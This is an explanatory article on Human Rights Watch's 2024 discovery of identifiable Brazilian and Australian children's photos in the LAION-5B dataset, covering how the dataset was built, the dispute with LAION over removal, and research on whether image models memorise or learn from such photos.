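# Human Rights Watch's 2024 finding of children's photos in the LAION-5B AI training dataset

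## What Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B

In June and July 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset for training AI, contained links to personal photos of identifiable children from Brazil and Australia. The dataset lists 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit that relies on volunteers, published it in 2022. Developers have used parts of it to train models that generate images from written descriptions, including the widely used Stable Diffusion. Hye Jung Han, a children's rights and technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, examined a tiny part of the list and found photos of births, birthday parties and school events, some with a child's name attached. LAION agreed to remove the links she reported, and Human Rights Watch used the finding to call for laws in both countries that would limit the collection and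 use of children's data.

### How LAION-5B came together

The data came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that has been collecting since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how their software searched the code of the archived pages for instructions to display an image and kept those that came with alt-text. Alt-text is a description that a site's owner attaches to a picture so that screen-reading software can read it aloud to a blind visitor or a search engine can index the page. The software paired each picture's web address with its alt-text, which served as the caption.

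About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures for filtering. LAION first dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. It did most of the filtering with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting sentence get similar lists. LAION compared the lists using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. Just under 6 billion of some 50 billion candidates remained. LAION also used CLIP to screen out illegal material, but it labelled pornographic and otherwise offensive images and left them in.

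The filters tested size, legality and whether the caption matched the picture. None of these tests excludes private family photos, and a snapshot with an accurate caption is likely to pass the matching test.

LAION released the dataset as a table without the images. Each row has an image's web address, caption, width and height, the similarity score, and a program's estimates of how likely the image is to be watermarked or unsafe. To train a model on the dataset, each developer has to download a separate copy of the images. LAION wrote a tool for this, img2dataset, which downloads each image from the site that hosts it, resizes it and stores it with its caption. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the dataset's announcement, states that one computer could download 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten could download the entire dataset in a week.

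In Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, a researcher who had checked many of LAION-5B's links for a Stanford University study said about 30 percent were already dead. Anyone who opened the links in 2024 therefore saw fewer pictures than a developer who had downloaded them in 2022. The Stanford study also found links to child sexual abuse material, which led LAION to take the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, almost six months before Human Rights Watch published anything about Brazil.

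Han told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that she examined a version of the dataset from before the withdrawal. Human Rights Watch's releases and her remarks to Ars Technica leave out where the copy came from and how she chose which rows to open. She may have used the index that LAION published along with the table, which lets a user search the images by typing a phrase or supplying a similar picture. The public search page has since closed, but Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the code still runs on a private computer. In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, a follow-up from later in 2024, Human Rights Watch pointed out that it could do the research only because LAION's dataset is open. Outsiders cannot inspect the datasets that AI companies build and keep private.

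### The photos

On 10 June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. On 3 July, it reported another 190 from every Australian state and territory in *Australia*. Han reported a smaller count in her Just Security article, *Children’s Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, with 41 photos of children among 600 images. The photos span childhood, from birth to the end of high school. Children and their relatives had posted many of them on personal blogs and on photo- and video-sharing sites. Schools and photographers working for families had uploaded others. Some had been online for a decade or more before LAION-5B existed.

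Children are identifiable mostly from the text around their pictures. One of the Brazilian photos shows a newborn in the state of Santa Catarina with an older child. The caption and the data embedded in the image file together gave both children's names and the name and exact location of the hospital. Cameras and phones save such data, often including the time and coordinates, when they take a picture, and it can remain in the file after the photo is uploaded. For one Australian photo, the caption alone gave the full names and ages of two boys and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch found no information about the boys anywhere else on the internet. A web address can also identify a child. Han's article describes a baby whose name was in the image's address and whose photo contained embedded data pointing to a relative's house.

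Many of the photos did not turn up in an ordinary web search, and some were missing even from the public versions of the sites they came from. Privacy lawyers call the protection that came from being hard to find "practical obscurity", a term Hong and colleagues take up. Anyone can open a photo on a little-read family blog, but almost nobody comes across it. A searchable table that lists the photo's address next to a child's name removes most of that protection.

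Some families had used privacy settings to limit who could find their images. One image was a close-up of two boys, taken from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. Whoever posted the video had set it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results and lets only people with the link watch it, though any of them can share the link. Human Rights Watch does not explain how the frame left YouTube, but given how LAION built the dataset, a page that Common Crawl copied must have displayed it with alt-text. YouTube's terms forbid most scraping (automated bulk collection from websites) of images that could identify a person, and a company spokesperson told Ars Technica that YouTube acts against it (*AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings*, 2024).

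The Australian photos also include First Nations children, with captions that named the people a child belonged to. For these children, Human Rights Watch also raised a harm unrelated to deepfakes. Many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of someone who has died while the community is in mourning. A family can ask a newspaper or website to take a picture down for that time, but it can't ask developers it has never heard of to remove copies it doesn't know about.

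Later coverage often gives a larger figure, 720, which is easy to misread because it counts children (362 Australian and 358 Brazilian), while the earlier figures of 190 and 170 count photos. Human Rights Watch arrived at the 720 figure after LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset on 30 August 2024. The figures are consistent if the average photo shows about two children, which is plausible for family and school pictures, so the increase from 360 to 720 need not mean that Han found more photos. LAION (2024) logged her reports as links, first 41 and then 358. The 41 matches the count in her Just Security article. The 358 matches the number of Brazilian children, and neither organisation has explained why. A better explanation may be that the links cover the photos from both countries, which total 360, since LAION confirmed the Australian photos on 1 June, two days after the date of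 the log entry.

The reported dates also appear to conflict. WIRED reported in June 2024 that some of the Brazilian pictures came from material posted as recently as 2023. LAION states that the dataset uses Common Crawl data up to September 2022, although it announced the dataset on 31 March of that year. Unless a website later put a new picture at an old address, one of these dates is wrong.

### How far the sample reaches

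Human Rights Watch described its sample only as less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, which is fewer than 5,850 of its 5.85 billion entries. Australia's ABC News (2024) reported a sample of exactly 5,850 images, so it may have presented the upper limit as a count. Han told Ars Technica that she found the Australian photos in a "random sample size of about 5,000". If "random" means that every row of the table had the same chance of selection, the share of such photos in the sample should be roughly the same as in the whole dataset.

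| Photos found | Images reviewed | Share of sample | Same share of 5.85 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, of children (no country given) | 600 | 6.8% | 400 million |
| 170, of Brazilian children | under 5,850 | over 2.9% | over 170 million |
| 190, of Australian children | about 5,000 | 3.8% | 222 million |

The Australian figure cannot be right. Australia has about 27 million people, fewer than six million of them under 18, so 222 million photos would be nearly forty for every child in the country. Counting everyone who was a child at some point between 2008 and 2022 roughly halves that, which is still far too many for one dataset. The photos would also make up almost a tenth of the 2.32 billion entries in LAION-5B's English-language part. The Brazilian figure has a similar problem. Beaumont counted 88 million entries in Portuguese, about half the number of Brazilian children's photos there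 would be if the sample were drawn evenly from the dataset. Photos captioned with little more than a name are in a separate part of the dataset, for entries to which LAION could not assign a language, but there would have to be a very large number of them to make up the difference.

Such shares, including one picture in 26 showing an Australian child, are even harder to believe given what the dataset mostly contains. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, an investigation of LAION-5B's contents, found that alt-text usually reflects what a site's owner wants search engines to pick up, and that commerce shapes the whole dataset. It therefore includes many pictures of things like sunglasses and swimsuits.

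Han told Ars Technica that one would expect more photos of cats, and told ABC News that children seemed over-represented in the dataset, which she called "quite strange". The likelier explanation is that her sample was unrepresentative. ABC News describes the sample as ranging from potatoes to planets to people, so Han did not look only at portraits. But searches for Australian places or schools, or consecutive rows from the same few websites, would still produce a high concentration of children's photos.

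LAION also objected, telling ABC News that such tiny amounts of data allow no conclusions. But a random sample of 5,000 would be large enough to put the Australian share between about 3.3 and 4.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, however large the dataset was. The weakness is in how Han picked the rows, which nobody has described.

Han's finding therefore proves that the photos were in the dataset, which LAION confirmed, but does not show how common such photos are. Human Rights Watch made a more modest claim about scale than the arithmetic above, calling the photos she found a likely "significant undercount". That claim holds even if she did not view a representative sample, as long as she did not open every relevant row in a table of nearly six billion.

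### What larger searches have found

A random sample exists for DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions that researchers published in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. Both datasets come from the same archive, and CommonPool's creators say the two overlap substantially. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the official small version, a random selection of 12.8 million entries, and searched it for personal information.

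They found children's names and faces, birth certificates, passport details and health information. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. Many of these images came from news articles and blogs, and the parents may well have agreed to that use alone. About 102,000 of the images had a location tag in their embedded data. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of those and found exact coordinates in 28.6 percent, which suggests that about 29,000 images in the small version alone have them. About 6 percent of the located images also had someone's full name in the file. These figures cover people of all ages, but they show that the Santa Catarina photo was not an isolated case.

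CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default. To test how well it works, the team ran a second face detector over 100,000 random images and checked by hand the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Because the sample was random, the rate of 48 in 100,000 can be extrapolated to roughly six million such images across CommonPool, counting only those in which the blurring tool missed every face.

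Han's figure can be roughly checked against the same numbers. Children under 13 made up 5.6 percent of the 854 images. The two detectors found faces in about a fifth to a quarter of all the images, so if that 5.6 percent held throughout, a little over 1 percent of the dataset would show a young child of any nationality. The true figure is probably lower, since the faces that the tool missed looked younger on average than the ones it caught. The comparison is imperfect because Han also counted teenagers and CommonPool is a different dataset from LAION-5B. Even so, Han's 3.8 percent for the children of one mid-sized country is far higher than this estimate for children of all nationalities.

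Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, avoided the sampling problem by searching all of LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds. LAION-400M is an earlier collection of 400 million English-language image-text pairs, which Schuhmann and colleagues describe as a subset of LAION-5B. Parents often post ultrasounds, which can include a name, a hospital and a date. For many children, an ultrasound is the first picture of them online.

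Lohanimit and colleagues trained a program to recognise ultrasounds and ran it over all 400 million entries. It flagged 1,364 images, and 833 remained after the team removed duplicates and mistakes, or about one entry in 480,000. Few were plain medical scans, and more often they showed couples holding up a scan, framed keepsakes or baby shower invitations. The invitations were the worst for privacy because they tended to include names, addresses, phone numbers and dates. Text-reading software found at least one such detail in 191 of the 833 images, and a name, place, date and phone number together in 18.

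The paper reports 1,193 private details, or 677 without duplicates, although its abstract refers to "thousands". Even the lower count is unreliable. When two of the researchers checked 200 of the images by hand, they found that the software had detected only 35 percent of the names, and that 38 percent of what it had labelled as names were something else.

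## The dispute between Human Rights Watch and LAION

LAION accepted that its dataset included links to the photos Han reported, but it disputed who should have kept them out and how much deleting them helps.

### Who should keep the photos out

Human Rights Watch's argument begins with what families expected when they posted. Han's finds included family videos with few views, and she told Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*, that the people who uploaded them probably "just wanted these videos shared with family and friends". The oldest material dates to 1994, when nobody could have foreseen image generators. Many of the children were too young to consent, and nobody asked their parents.

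Han concluded that whoever collects the data bears the duty. She asked LAION to keep children's personal data out of future datasets and to scan regularly for any that got in. In June 2024 she told Roytburg that LAION had committed to neither. In Ars Technica's *AI trained on photos from kids’ entire childhood without their consent*, she argued that families should not have to guard against a technology that is "fundamentally impossible to protect against".

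LAION's argument begins with the fact that its dataset only lists the photos' addresses, while the photos themselves sit on the servers of blogs, schools and video sites. If LAION deletes a row from its table, the photo stays online, and the next company to scrape the web can add it to a dataset closed to outsiders. In its fullest reply, to the Australian technology publication Information Age, LAION denied that the photos had been private, arguing that Han could only have found material that was on the public internet, and called removal at the source the most effective protection.

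Human Rights Watch at first put this position more harshly than LAION had. Its release on Brazil (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reported LAION as saying that children and their guardians "were responsible for removing" the photos. The Australian release also paraphrased LAION at first, but Human Rights Watch replaced the paraphrase with a direct quotation on 3 July, the day of publication. In the quotation, LAION asks for help without assigning blame, urging Human Rights Watch to contact the families and "encourage removing the content from public domains, which will help prevent its recirculation". The Brazilian release kept the old wording, which Ars Technica had already printed in quotation marks as if LAION had written it. The paraphrase was still close to LAION's general view. That same week, LAION told Information Age that "Parents should behave responsibly" and keep sensitive data about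 their children off the public internet.

Han told Ars Technica that asking parents to take photos down was "not just unrealistic, but frankly, outrageous".

LAION is right that when a site's owner deletes a photo, the link stops working in every copy of LAION-5B, including copies that LAION can't reach. But LAION also publishes captions, and a caption like the one that identified the two boys in Perth stays in the dataset after the photo has gone from the web.

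LAION's *FAQ* explains that LAION also handled the pictures themselves while filtering them, then discarded them. It was already running software to flag unsafe pictures, so it could have run another program to look for children. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, also thought that sharing links could carry responsibility. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes a chat message in which he guessed that distributing a link to an abuse image "can be deemed illegal". He was writing about criminal images, though, and family photos are lawful.

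Removing photos at the source is also difficult for parents. The Australian consumer group CHOICE notes in *Photos of Australian kids found in huge AI training data set* that a child's picture can get online through schools, daycare centres and sports clubs, without the parents posting it. Parents can't ask for the removal of a photo they don't know about, and Hong and colleagues raise the same objection to opt-out schemes.

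Han wanted Common Crawl to stop collecting children's data as well. But Rich Skrenta, the head of Common Crawl, thought that checking and filtering the material was LAION's job, as O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Skrenta has the better argument on this point, because Common Crawl mostly stores the text and code of web pages, while LAION opened the pictures and chose which ones to list.

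### How LAION removed the links

LAION was already cleaning the dataset when Han contacted it, because the Stanford study had found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), relied heavily on hashes, which are short codes computed from image files. Child protection organisations keep the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can find matches without looking at any pictures. Thiel also used image classifiers and looked for entries that closely resembled the matches. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

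The abuse images found earlier record crimes. According to Lavoipierre's (2024) ABC News report, *The World's Largest AI Models Were Trained Using Images of Australian Children*, Han reported ordinary family photos, and her sample contained no new abuse images.

LAION learned of Thiel's study from Bloomberg a day before its release. When it took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023, it also withdrew LAION-400M and urged anyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it. It called the withdrawal temporary in its notice, LAION (2023). LAION later complained that Stanford should have warned it before telling the press, whereas Han sent LAION her links before she published.

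Over the following months, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION about 16 million hashes. LAION compared these, and another list from Thiel, with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, and found 2,236 matches. It treats that number as an upper limit on the links to known abuse images because many of the links were probably dead.

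LAION logged Han's reports on 30 May 2024, although Ars Technica wrote in June that she had first contacted the organization a few weeks before that date. On 1 June, LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the photos and promised to remove them and to tell Human Rights Watch once it had.

For the next three months, public accounts conflicted over whether LAION had removed the links. On 10 June Ars Technica reported that LAION had worked with Human Rights Watch to remove them. At the start of July LAION told Lavoipierre that "we remove all the private children data", and told Information Age that it had removed the Australian links. But Han told Ars Technica in July that the Brazilian links were still there as of her latest exchange with LAION. In a submission to an Australian Senate committee, Human Rights Watch (2024) stated that LAION had sent no confirmation by 9 July. Human Rights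 Watch (2024) reported the same status as of 16 August in a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. That submission was already out of date when Human Rights Watch put it online on 11 September.

Both sides may have been telling the truth. The dataset was offline throughout, so LAION could have deleted rows from a working copy that nobody else could check. ABC News and Information Age added to the confusion by reporting in July that the dataset was already public again. LAION republished it only on 30 August, as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. On 3 September Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos it had reported were no longer in the dataset.

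### The 399 links

The two organisations describe the same removal differently. LAION counted 399 links in Han's two reports, inspected them, and concluded that only some led to private information about children. It could not confirm this for "many others", but removed every matching link as a precaution. Human Rights Watch wrote that LAION had confirmed its finding that "some children’s photos were accompanied by sensitive information". The two accounts are compatible, since both concern only some of the photos, but Human Rights Watch doesn't mention the links that LAION could not confirm, and LAION doesn't say how many there were.

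Human Rights Watch and LAION probably disagree about what counts as private. Human Rights Watch treats a recognisable photo of a child as personal data, with or without a name. LAION seems to have looked for additional identifying information, such as a name or an address. Yet in its FAQ, LAION cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and invites people to ask for an entry to be removed if the picture shows them. By that standard, every link to a photo of a recognisable child would qualify for removal.

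The 399 links don't match any public count of photos either. The closest total is 401, the sum of the 360 photos in the two releases and the 41 in Han's Just Security article, so the links may cover all three publications. LAION published a count of matches for each list of abuse hashes but not for Han's links, so outsiders can't tell how many rows it deleted because of her links.

### What the removal reached

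Human Rights Watch called the removal proof that children's data can be taken out of a training dataset. There was little doubt that this could be done for links someone had already found, since LAION only has to delete a row. The hard part is finding the rows, which Han had already done for LAION.

Old copies of LAION-5B are unchanged unless their owners act. LAION says they can compare the old table with Re-LAION-5B and delete every row that is missing from the new one. This removes tens of millions of rows, because LAION also cut entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose text looked suspicious. With so many rows removed, it is hard to use the comparison to pick out the abuse links. Owners who delete the missing rows also delete Han's links, without needing to know which ones they are.

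But LAION can't make anyone run it, and concedes in the FAQ that past releases circulate through torrents, a form of file-sharing with no central server to shut down. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also warns that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central body hosts the images. Lohanimit and colleagues chose LAION-400M for their ultrasound search partly because it was publicly available, although LAION had withdrawn it in December 2023.

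Other datasets built from Common Crawl, such as CommonPool, may list the same photos. Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets.

The removal also did not change any model that developers had already trained. In *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (O'Brien, 2024), Thiel praised LAION's clean-up of the abuse links but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The company Runway took an old version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, the day before Re-LAION-5B came out, but many people already had it on their own computers.

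### Whether LAION could screen for children

LAION has not announced the regular scans that Han asked for. Its account of Re-LAION-5B describes hash lists and filters aimed at abuse material and pornography, and its current FAQ describes removal on request. Hash lists would not help with family photos, because no organisation keeps a list of those. To find them, LAION would need software that recognises children in pictures nobody has flagged.

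Two research teams have measured how well such software works. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, labelled 10,000 captioned web images by hand, 1,675 of which showed a child. They tested a language model that read only the captions, an Amazon service that estimates age from faces, and the two together. Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, cite Human Rights Watch's finding as a reason for their work. They asked a model that answers questions about pictures whether each picture contained a child. In the table, false alarms are the share of pictures without a child that the software flagged as containing one.

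| Team | Method | Test pictures | Children's pictures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | Captions | 10,000 web images | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Kireev and colleagues | Faces | 10,000 web images | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Kireev and colleagues | Captions and faces | 10,000 web images | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Caetano and colleagues | Questions to a model | 1,364 Instagram images | 99.0% | 24.4% |
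| Caetano and colleagues | Questions to a model | 100,000 Flickr images | 71.7% | 16.2% |

The 99 percent result is inflated because Caetano and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of model and question on those same 1,364 images. The result fell sharply on the larger set. They attribute part of the drop to wrong labels in the Flickr data, where some people labeled "girls" were adult women. Teenagers were hard to classify in both sets. Face-based software has a different weakness, since it misses children who are facing away from the camera.

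If one entry in a hundred in LAION-5B shows a child, a scan that finds three-quarters of those entries would still miss about 14 million. It would also delete many other entries. When Caetano and colleagues ran their method on a full collection of 272,245 Instagram pictures, it flagged 15 percent. At that rate LAION would lose about 900 million entries, five times as many as it cut from the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B, though Instagram probably has more pictures of people than the web as a whole. Many of those deletions would protect nobody, because the software can't tell a private snapshot from an advertisement with a child model.

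Kireev and colleagues paid about $12 to check 10,000 images. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would cost roughly $7 million. LAION is a volunteer organisation and can't pay that, but it could run a free model on donated computers. It still could not promise a dataset without children's photos, but even a poor scan would remove millions of them, far more than the few hundred Han found by hand.

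### Open and closed datasets

LAION's best argument is that Han could examine the dataset because it was public, as Human Rights Watch concedes. LAION publishes its datasets so that outsiders can inspect them, report faults and repeat experiments. Thiel's study and the audits by Hong and Lohanimit also depended on open datasets. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it does not use LAION's data, but outsiders cannot check how many family photos are in the data it does use. LAION has therefore drawn public criticism for a practice that its closed competitors may share.

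LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, also defends openness as a way to keep a few powerful companies from controlling AI. Thiel disagreed about this dataset. He told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation, if it was made at all, and should not have been released "without a lot more rigorous attention".

LAION made its dataset public, so anyone could search it for children's photos, and the index that helps researchers find them also helps stalkers. Publication also made the photos harder to withdraw, because people had been downloading the table for almost two years by the time Han looked. A company with a private dataset can delete a photo from its only copy, though it has little reason to look for one.

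LAION could have checked the dataset before publishing it. Stanford's researchers acknowledged that LAION had tried to filter out sexual images of children, but suggested that the filtering would have worked better if LAION had consulted child safety experts earlier. LAION could have asked those experts about family photos too. It has since become somewhat more cautious about access. Anyone who wants Re-LAION-5B must state an affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION strongly advises against building products on the data, but it released both versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

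## Whether photos in training data put children at risk

Human Rights Watch argued that companies train models on the photos listed in LAION-5B, that the models leak those photos or learn from them how to depict other children, and that people then use the models to make malicious deepfakes. It concluded that the presence of Brazilian children in the dataset "substantially amplifies the existing risk" that someone will steal a child's likeness. The evidence is much better for some steps in this argument than for others.

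### Which photos developers trained on

Developers usually train on only part of LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch did not trace any photo to a particular model in its 2024 releases, although it later described the Australian photos as "scraped and used to train AI models" (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

Outsiders can work out roughly which photos qualified for training the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a fact sheet from CompVis, the research group behind those versions, lists several rounds of training. The first drew on the English-language part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion entries. It ran for 237,000 steps of 2,048 images each, so it covered about 485 million images, at most about a fifth of that part. The second used 170 million pictures at least 1,024 pixels wide and high. For version 1.2, CompVis returned to pictures with English captions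 and kept only those that were at least 512 by 512 pixels and that a program had rated as attractive. That round processed about a billion images, counting repeats. The English part has at most 488 million pictures that large, so the model was trained on each selected picture at least twice on average.

An Australian photo with an English caption could therefore have been included at several points. A sharp professional portrait was much more likely to be included than a small snapshot on an old blog.

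Most of the Brazilian photos probably never reached these versions, because LAION put pictures with Portuguese captions outside the English part. The second round of training is the exception because its data was not all English, although CompVis summarises it that way. Schuhmann and colleagues counted only 76 million pictures above 1,024 pixels in the English part, so more than half of the round's 170 million must have come from elsewhere. LAION also lists the high-resolution set as a subset of the whole multilingual dataset. Only about one in 40 entries in identified languages other than English is that large. If the 170 Brazilian photos were typical in size and all had Portuguese captions, four or five would have been large enough to be included.

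Later models could be trained on a wider range of photos. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained version 2 from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B that was filtered to remove pornography but could include photos with Portuguese captions. Hong and colleagues report that Midjourney and Google's Imagen were also trained on parts of LAION-5B.

### Whether a model can reproduce a family photo

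Human Rights Watch wrote that AI models can output exact copies of their training material, such as medical records and pictures of real people. LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim, but both statements are too broad.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to predict the noise. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's written prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, but if the model has memorised a training image, prompting it with that image's caption can produce nearly the same picture again and again.

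Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used this repetition to find memorised images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, 175 million in total. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared it with the training images. They ran smaller tests on Imagen, and also tested the most unusual pictures in each model's training data, reasoning that a model might memorise an unusual picture even if it appears only once.

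| Model | Training pictures tried | Pictures reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (109 when judged by eye) |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

These results contradict LAION's denial, at least for photos of people. A recognisable person was the main subject in 58 percent of the copies from Stable Diffusion. Given only the name of a public figure, "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produced a near-perfect copy of her Wikipedia portrait. Nasr and colleagues warned only that a future model trained on medical records would probably leak them.

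But Stable Diffusion reproduced only about one in 3,700 of the pictures it was most likely to reproduce, and most of those appeared at least 100 times in the training data. CompVis acknowledges that the model memorised some duplicated images and says it took no extra steps to remove duplicates. Schuhmann and colleagues had removed duplicates only when they shared a web address, so a publicity photo on hundreds of websites stayed in the dataset hundreds of times. A family photo on one little-read blog would normally appear once. Stable Diffusion is therefore least likely to reproduce the photos that were hardest to find before LAION listed them.

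A photo can be at risk even if it appears only once in the training data. The three unusual pictures that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none in 10,000 attempts, which suggests a rate below about three in 10,000 for such pictures, but only with this method of extraction. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's greater size and its longer training on fewer images.

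More recent theory helps to explain why copying is rare. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a diffusion model needs a roughly fixed amount of training to make good pictures, but the amount of training before it starts to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Developers using very large datasets normally stop training long before memorisation starts. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls this a convincing explanation of why models in practical use show no strong memorisation. It is less reassuring for duplicated pictures, because the model trains on them far more often than on the rest.

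Experiments from 2026 fit this pattern. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without knowing any captions. They found stock photos, brand watermarks and templates from shopping sites, including a room with a yellow chair that many sellers had used to display different artworks. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, tested a countermeasure on 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 prompts known to trigger it in version 2.0. Copying therefore occurs in both versions, but these prompts are very few compared with the number of training images.

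Autoregressive image generators, which build a picture by predicting each piece from those before it, can leak more training data than diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting up to 698 training images from autoregressive models, and privacy leakage at least ten times that of diffusion models of similar quality. Reassuring results from Stable Diffusion therefore can't be assumed to hold for every newer system. A failed extraction also doesn't prove that a model has not memorised a picture, because, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, researchers may be unable to extract everything a model has memorised.

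A model could also invade a child's privacy by generating a new picture in which the child is recognisable. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images this takes. They prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for portraits of hundreds of celebrities and politicians by name, then compared the generated faces with real ones. The resemblance jumped at 234 training images for politicians and 364 for celebrities in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities in version 2.1. The models seemed to learn less about any one face from group photos.

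A few photos of a child on a family blog are far fewer than these numbers, so typing the child's name into one of these models should not produce the child's face. Verma and colleagues did not study what happens when a user gives an already trained model extra pictures of one person.

### What children's photos contribute together

The stronger part of Human Rights Watch's argument concerns the photos collectively. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, such as drawing a zebra on a sofa after training on separate pictures of zebras and sofas. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary photos of children and on sexual images of adults may be able to produce sexual images of children, even with no abuse images in its training data. LAION-5B contained both kinds of lawful picture, because LAION labelled pornography but left it in. Removing the links to abuse images that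 Stanford found therefore doesn't remove the danger.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, asked whether removing pictures of children from training data would prevent models from generating child sexual abuse material. They first tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned web pictures. The best found 94 percent of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35 percent of those without. They think another team's figure of 99 percent is probably too high, because that team tested only children's pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

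Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on two collections of web pictures, with and without filtering. They measured how hard it was to make each model draw a child wearing glasses, and people judged the results. This task was a stand-in for generating abuse images, which they did not work with for legal and ethical reasons. Both tasks require combining two ideas.

With filtering, this took only a few more attempts. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and none to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Even a perfect filter would not be enough for open-weight models. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds and young mothers.

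One result directly supports Human Rights Watch. Children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' images, so photos of children in training data affect how well a model depicts young children. Creţu and colleagues also note that offenders favour the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which CompVis trained on LAION's data.

The same experiment shows that any single photo has little effect on what a model can do. The smaller collection had about 160,000 pictures of children before filtering and nearly 10,000 afterwards, and the model trained on the filtered collection could still draw a child. Removing the 360 photos from Brazil and Australia that Human Rights Watch reported can't have noticeably affected a model trained on LAION-5B, because the dataset probably contains tens of millions of children's pictures. A limit on the use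 of children's photos would have to cover nearly all of them to have much effect, and these results suggest that even this would not stop someone who can alter the model.

Human Rights Watch also made the narrower claim that photos of Brazilian children help models produce realistic images of Brazilian children. This is plausible, because CompVis warns that its model often treats white people and Western culture as the default after training on mainly English captions, and more pictures from Brazil could correct some of that. But Creţu and colleagues compared models trained on more and fewer photos of children of every kind, so their results can't show what photos of children from one country add.

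### The school deepfake cases

Both releases supported the argument with cases of abuse. According to Human Rights Watch, at least 85 girls in six Brazilian states had reported that classmates used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. The Australian release cited about 50 girls from Melbourne who, in June 2024, reported similar images that had circulated online.

In both groups, the perpetrators took photos from the girls' social media profiles and gave them to an AI tool. The tool took each girl's face from that photo and did not need to have been trained on pictures of her, so the same thing could have happened if LAION-5B had never listed one. Human Rights Watch did not name the tools, so readers cannot tell from its account whether they were trained on LAION's data.

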